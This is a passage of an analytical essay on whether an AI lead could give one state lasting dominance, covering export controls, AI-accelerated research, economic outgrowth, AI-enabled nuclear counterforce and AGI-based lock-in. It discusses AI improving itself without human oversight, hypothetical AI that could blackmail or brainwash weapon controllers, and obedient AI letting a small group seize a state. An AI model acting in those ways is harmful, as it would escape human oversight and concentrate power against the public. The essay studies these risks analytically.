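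An offer of this kind would be a useful test of American motives. If China accepted the same safety rules and inspections as everyone else, a government that mainly feared dangerous AI would let it have chips, while one that wanted permanent advantage would still refuse or would set conditions it knew China could not meet. No American administration has made such an offer, so the test has no result yet.

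China might turn the offer down anyway. Accepting would make it more dependent on a supplier that changed its mind about the H20 twice within a few months, and Xi has told officials to build an AI industry that China alone controls. The United States would fear that China could collect the chips and then break the rules, since it would be hard to take a million chips back.

Remote access would lessen the American problem. If Chinese companies rented computing power in a third country, the chips would never be in China, and the host could cut the companies off if they broke the rules. The November 2026 rule restricts this arrangement by requiring a licence, so a later administration could still allow it for Chinese companies that accept inspections. China would still need some assurance that the host would not cut it off arbitrarily, perhaps by having data centres in several countries that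 Washington does not control.

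## Whether an AI lead could last longer than earlier leads

Export bans might keep China a few months or years behind. That delay would give the leader a permanent advantage only if it could use the time to do something its rivals couldn't later undo. Earlier leaders, including Britain with its machinery and the United States with the atomic bomb, mostly couldn't do this.

People who expect an AI lead to last longer than earlier leads usually point to one of three mechanisms. AI could speed up AI research, so that the leader keeps pulling further ahead. It could make the leader's economy grow until everyone else's is tiny by comparison. Or it could let the leader destroy or block its rivals' nuclear weapons.

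### AI that speeds up AI research

The faster AI progresses, the more the present American lead of three to eight months matters. If capability doubles every d months, a leader that is L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. The same eight-month lead gives a 4-fold gap in capability if doubling takes four months, and a 256-fold gap if it takes one month.

*METR Time Horizons* describes a rough way to measure how fast AI is actually improving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can usually complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In an analysis that ran up to 2025, the time horizon of recent models doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, an eight-month lag means the American model can handle tasks about five hours long when the Chinese one can handle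 one-hour tasks, which is a real advantage but hardly enough to dominate the world.

A steady pace also keeps the ratio between leader and rival constant. The ratio grows only while progress is accelerating, and it can shrink again. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls from four months to one, stays there for a year, and then returns to four, and the rival follows the same path eight months later. The ratio climbs from 4-fold to 256-fold over the first eight months, stays there for four more, and falls back to 4-fold over the next eight. The leader has an enormous lead for less than a year. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use that time to stop its rival's burst of progress, or sustain its own for much longer.

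AI already does a good deal of AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. The same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

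Three days of output per human day speeds up research by less than a factor of three, because some of the work still has to wait for people or for experiments to finish. If AI does half of a project ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would at most double the speed in that case. The unautomated part has to shrink almost to nothing before research can become many times faster.

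The most striking evidence of a faster pace concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he recognised that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

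OpenAI's recent rapid progress could be the start of compounding, in which AI speeds up its own development, but the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it benefited from two years of ordinary human research at once, and could then quickly train larger models on computing power it had not been able to use before. If gw is right, progress should slow down once OpenAI has worked through this backlog of research gains, whereas compounding would make progress faster still.

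Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Loss may now be changing without a matching change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

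AI progress has sped up before without any sign of runaway acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. A new method can speed up progress for a while even if AI contributes little to the research.

The evidence from late 2026 therefore fits compounding but does not establish it, and it is about only one American company. Nobody outside Chinese laboratories knows how much AI is speeding up their research. If AI helps those laboratories as much as it helps OpenAI, they may follow the same path a few months later.

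The leading companies may also choose to slow down. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, does not want AI to improve itself without human oversight. If only American companies observed such limits, they would give up some of their lead just as it was about to grow.

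### How large a gap dominance needs

A widening lead might still be too small to give a state dominance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. They think dominance may require a lead of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15.

The requirement could be demanding, though these numbers are only illustrations. If each level is a doubling of capability, a 15-level gap is a factor of about 33,000. To open such a gap, a leader eight months ahead would need its AI to double in capability every 16 days. Doubling every month would give it a lead of only eight levels.

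Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a lead that large would be hard to build. If each increase in computing power and data brings a smaller improvement than the last, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also distill or steal the leader's model. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can withstand the most capable governments. Reaching level four or five would probably take much longer than a few months. A frightened rival could also slow the leader down through sabotage.

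The argument about diminishing returns has an acknowledged gap. Better AI might find more efficient ways to train the next model, which might in turn find better ways still. Progress could then stay fast even if extra chips and data brought less and less. Much of the case for a runaway lead depends on whether these efficiency gains would also shrink with each step, which is unknown.

A state with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into a lead in power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics, which could speed up weapons production, has been slow. This objection is weaker if the leading state has years to build factories, so it matters how fast its economy could grow.

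### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate without attacking or threatening anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. He calls his conclusions tentative and does not address whether other countries would go to war to prevent this.

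Suppose a state produces 25% of the world's output, about the American share today, and AI lets its economy grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its share would reach 99% after about 24 years. But if the rest of the world also began growing by 30% a year, the state's share would stop rising.

| When the rest of the world starts growing by 30% | The leader's share |
|---|---|
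| 8 months later | Stops at 28% |
| 2 years later | Stops at 35% |
| 10 years later | Stops at 77% |
| Never | Reaches 99% after about 24 years |

A lead as short as the current one in AI would barely change the balance of power. Faster growth would make one country dominant only if the others were kept from sharing in it for decades.

Davidson thinks growth after AGI might keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. At present an economy can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce still more output. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives

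Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Imagine two countries that get the same technology on the same day, one with twice the output of the other. If the larger starts by growing at 10% a year, the smaller starts at 5%. After five years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one, and after nine years it is 11 times the size. Just before the end of the tenth year it is about 100 times the size. In this model a lead in size grows even if there is no lead in technology.

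The equation gives infinite output in year ten, so no real economy could follow it for long. But Davidson finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, AI and robots could double in number within weeks, which would let a leader pull far ahead before its growth levelled off.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single large economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and tried to grow without trading, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half. He points out that Britain's share increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is a little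 generous, since Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output for its share to grow that much. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be painful. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break in which every country's output falls to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy were soon doubling every year, it would make up the loss quickly. The leader might not even need to break off trade, since it could use the threat to get a deal that kept it ahead.

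Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Imitating something is usually easier than discovering it, which is why Japan and China could grow so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI could spread new technology faster still. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories. American companies would compete to sell this advice, so German firms might keep much of the profit. The robots would also be in Germany, where each generation would build the next.

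To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making some of their most profitable sales. It would also have to keep physical products from reaching other countries, since a rival could take a robot apart to see how it worked. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort that would conflict with many American values, especially if it meant shutting out other democracies. He thinks it more likely that a bloc of democracies would extend the present chip bans to keep authoritarian countries behind, or that a small group would seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control its trade.

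A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the essay, replies that secrets may become much easier to keep. Once AI systems do all the research, no human needs to know the results, so no human can leak them or sell them to a foreign government. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. This is a good answer to spying on laboratories but a weaker one to the German factory, because a technology has to be sent abroad to earn money there.

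Whether a leading country outgrows the world therefore depends heavily on what it wants. A research lead might widen without anyone planning it, but the country would have to keep refusing profitable trade to stop others from catching up. If Ding is right that the gains from a general-purpose technology go to the countries that spread it fastest, refusing trade would also slow the leader's growth.

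A coalition that tried this would also risk splitting. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing obvious stops 26 of the winners from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer never to start. A single country faces less of this risk, since its government can stop part of its economy from breaking away, and allies with a strong common ideology might trust each other enough to go ahead.

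A country with 90% of world output might not keep that share. Once it had discovered everything useful, its growth would slow, and others could catch up. Davidson suggests it could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader took 90% of the rest, its rivals could eventually match its technology and still have far less energy. This is the clearest way for a temporary lead to become permanent, though it requires engineering that nobody can yet do, and rivals would have to let it happen.

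### Escaping nuclear retaliation

North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. James Fearon uses this example in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues to argue that wealth no longer determines which states can defend themselves. If he is right, even a country with 99% of world output could not safely conquer one with a few hundred well-hidden warheads.

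Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of destruction. A weak state defending its survival may accept more risk than a strong state that wants something from it.

To escape this position, a leader would have to destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one weapon survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

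| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that at least one of 100 survives |
|---|---|
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

In practice, failures would often happen together. A single mistake about where submarines patrol could spare several at once. The chance of a perfect strike is therefore higher than the table shows, but an imperfect strike would also be much worse for the attacker.

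The attacker would also have to know how reliable its plan was. Fearon thinks this is close to impossible, because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. Simulations would depend on assumptions that the enemy is trying to make false. He draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to find every weapon by combining data from many sensors. Decoys make the problem harder, and the defender can keep adding them.

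A state that feared for its submarines would have other choices. Fearon mentions a suggestion that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior, where enemy navies can't follow. Against a perfect missile shield, a state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks to protect them from hackers. A successful cyberattack would probably disable those systems only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

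Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment reach similar conclusions in their interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy and enormous, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could pick out faint signals by combining data from thousands of sensors, but a navy could confuse the AI by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Missile launchers on land are easier targets, since satellites can photograph them and AI is good at searching photographs, but a defender could still use netting, decoys or faster vehicles.

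They also ask what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. To act on that claim, the president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, even though a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The best reply is that an attacker can combine systems, none of which has to be nearly perfect. If it destroys 99% of the weapons and its defences stop 90% of the rest, each weapon has only a 0.1% chance of getting through. With 100 weapons, the defences cut the chance that at least one gets through from 63% to about 10%. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, argues that missile defence is what makes such a strike workable. The United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success, but AI might make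 interceptors and satellites cheap enough to build in huge numbers. Most nuclear-armed countries also keep many of their weapons at known bases in peacetime.

Detection could improve quickly as well. *AI and International Security* (2026), the OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues that imagines undersea sensing advancing ten times as fast, gives the example of superconductors. These are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they have to be kept very cold. If AI helped to discover ones that work at higher temperatures, navies could more easily deploy large networks of them. Nobody has confirmed such a discovery yet.

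The defender would also be improving, so the outcome depends on which side adapts faster. The Modern War Institute article suggests that any decisive lead in finding weapons might be brief and hard to recognise at the time. Pimpale replies that a leader with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. But the defender's task is often cheaper. For example, a convincing decoy costs much less to build than a worldwide network of sensors that can tell it from a real weapon.

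Winter-Levy adds that some advances would be much easier to hide than others. A rival might not notice if the United States began using AI to get more out of the satellite pictures it already collects. The rival would almost certainly notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors placed across an ocean, and it would have time to respond while the United States built them. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. That is several times the present research lead, so the lead would have to grow a great deal first, or at least last through years of construction.

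Fearon's case is strong for any AI that resembles a very good team of engineers, but weaker for superintelligence. He sets aside some possibilities, such as AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, because no policy could protect against every imaginable power. That is a reasonable way to plan, but it does not show that those powers are impossible. It would be safer to conclude that escaping retaliation is very hard than that no AI could ever do it.

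A rival's efforts to keep its deterrent could themselves be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a frightened government might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Both measures would make the country harder to disarm with a surprise attack, but would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

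Even if nuclear deterrence survives, an AI lead could matter a great deal. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons did not let the United States stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk their own cities. A country with far better AI could repeatedly win wars like that one without invading a nuclear power. The loser of the AI race would keep its own territory but lose most of its influence elsewhere.

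A state might therefore gain a permanent advantage without having a decisive one. Its rivals would be like North Korea, safe from invasion but unable to catch up. They could threaten nuclear war to get better terms, but the threat would be believable only if they cared enormously about the issue, as they might if they were being shut out of most of the solar system's energy.

### Whether anything could last that long

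A state so far ahead that no outsider could threaten it might still fall apart, as past empires in strong positions did. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove most of the causes of such collapses. They think that if an institution built on AGI began with uncontested military and economic power, it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue that this will be possible, not that it is likely or that anyone ought to do it.

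Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Laws and scriptures last longer, but people have to guess what the writers would have thought about a new problem. An AI system could learn an institution's aims in enough detail to answer such questions centuries later. It would not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

Copying also protects against small errors. If each of three copies of a record has a 1% chance of being wrong and the institution follows the majority, the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart and avoid giving them all the same flaw.

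The AI's goals might still drift as it learned new things. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting an original version for important decisions and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could also consult many systems with slightly different experiences and have them vote. A cautious institution could forbid any line of thought that seemed likely to change its values, even if that ended progress in philosophy. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure of this part of the argument than of the part about storing information, and it assumes that people will have learned how to give AI the goals they intend.

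An institution needs an extremely low risk of collapse to last for a very long time. With a 1% risk each year, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. With a 0.1% risk, it has a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million a year. No human institution has come close to that. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that the first version of an institution would not need to be that stable, because it might aim to survive for a few decades and use the time to make itself more stable.

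States also depend on human supporters, and many governments have fallen because soldiers or police joined a revolt or stood aside. A state whose machines did this work would not have to worry about loyalty in the same way. It could also watch everyone closely enough to stop people from building a rival power. The essay acknowledges how repressive such an institution could be and counts locking in bad values as a possible catastrophe.

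The same machines would make it easier to seize power from within. A general who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade thousands of people to join. With an army of obedient machines, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might only need to control the instructions. The stronger the state became, the more there would be to gain by capturing it. Finnveden and his co-authors would make the AI loyal to the institution's goals rather than to any person, but whoever writes those goals could secretly include loyalty to themselves.

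The state's advantage over other countries could survive a coup, but the coup's leaders would then control it instead of the people who had sought it, perhaps to protect democracy. This gives a democratic government a reason not to build such a system even if it would work perfectly.

Elections pose a milder form of the same problem, because voters can replace a government that wants to dominate with one that would rather share power. A state that remains democratic therefore can't guarantee that it will keep its advantage. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting. The leading state's citizens could then still give up its advantage, even though foreign governments couldn't undo it.
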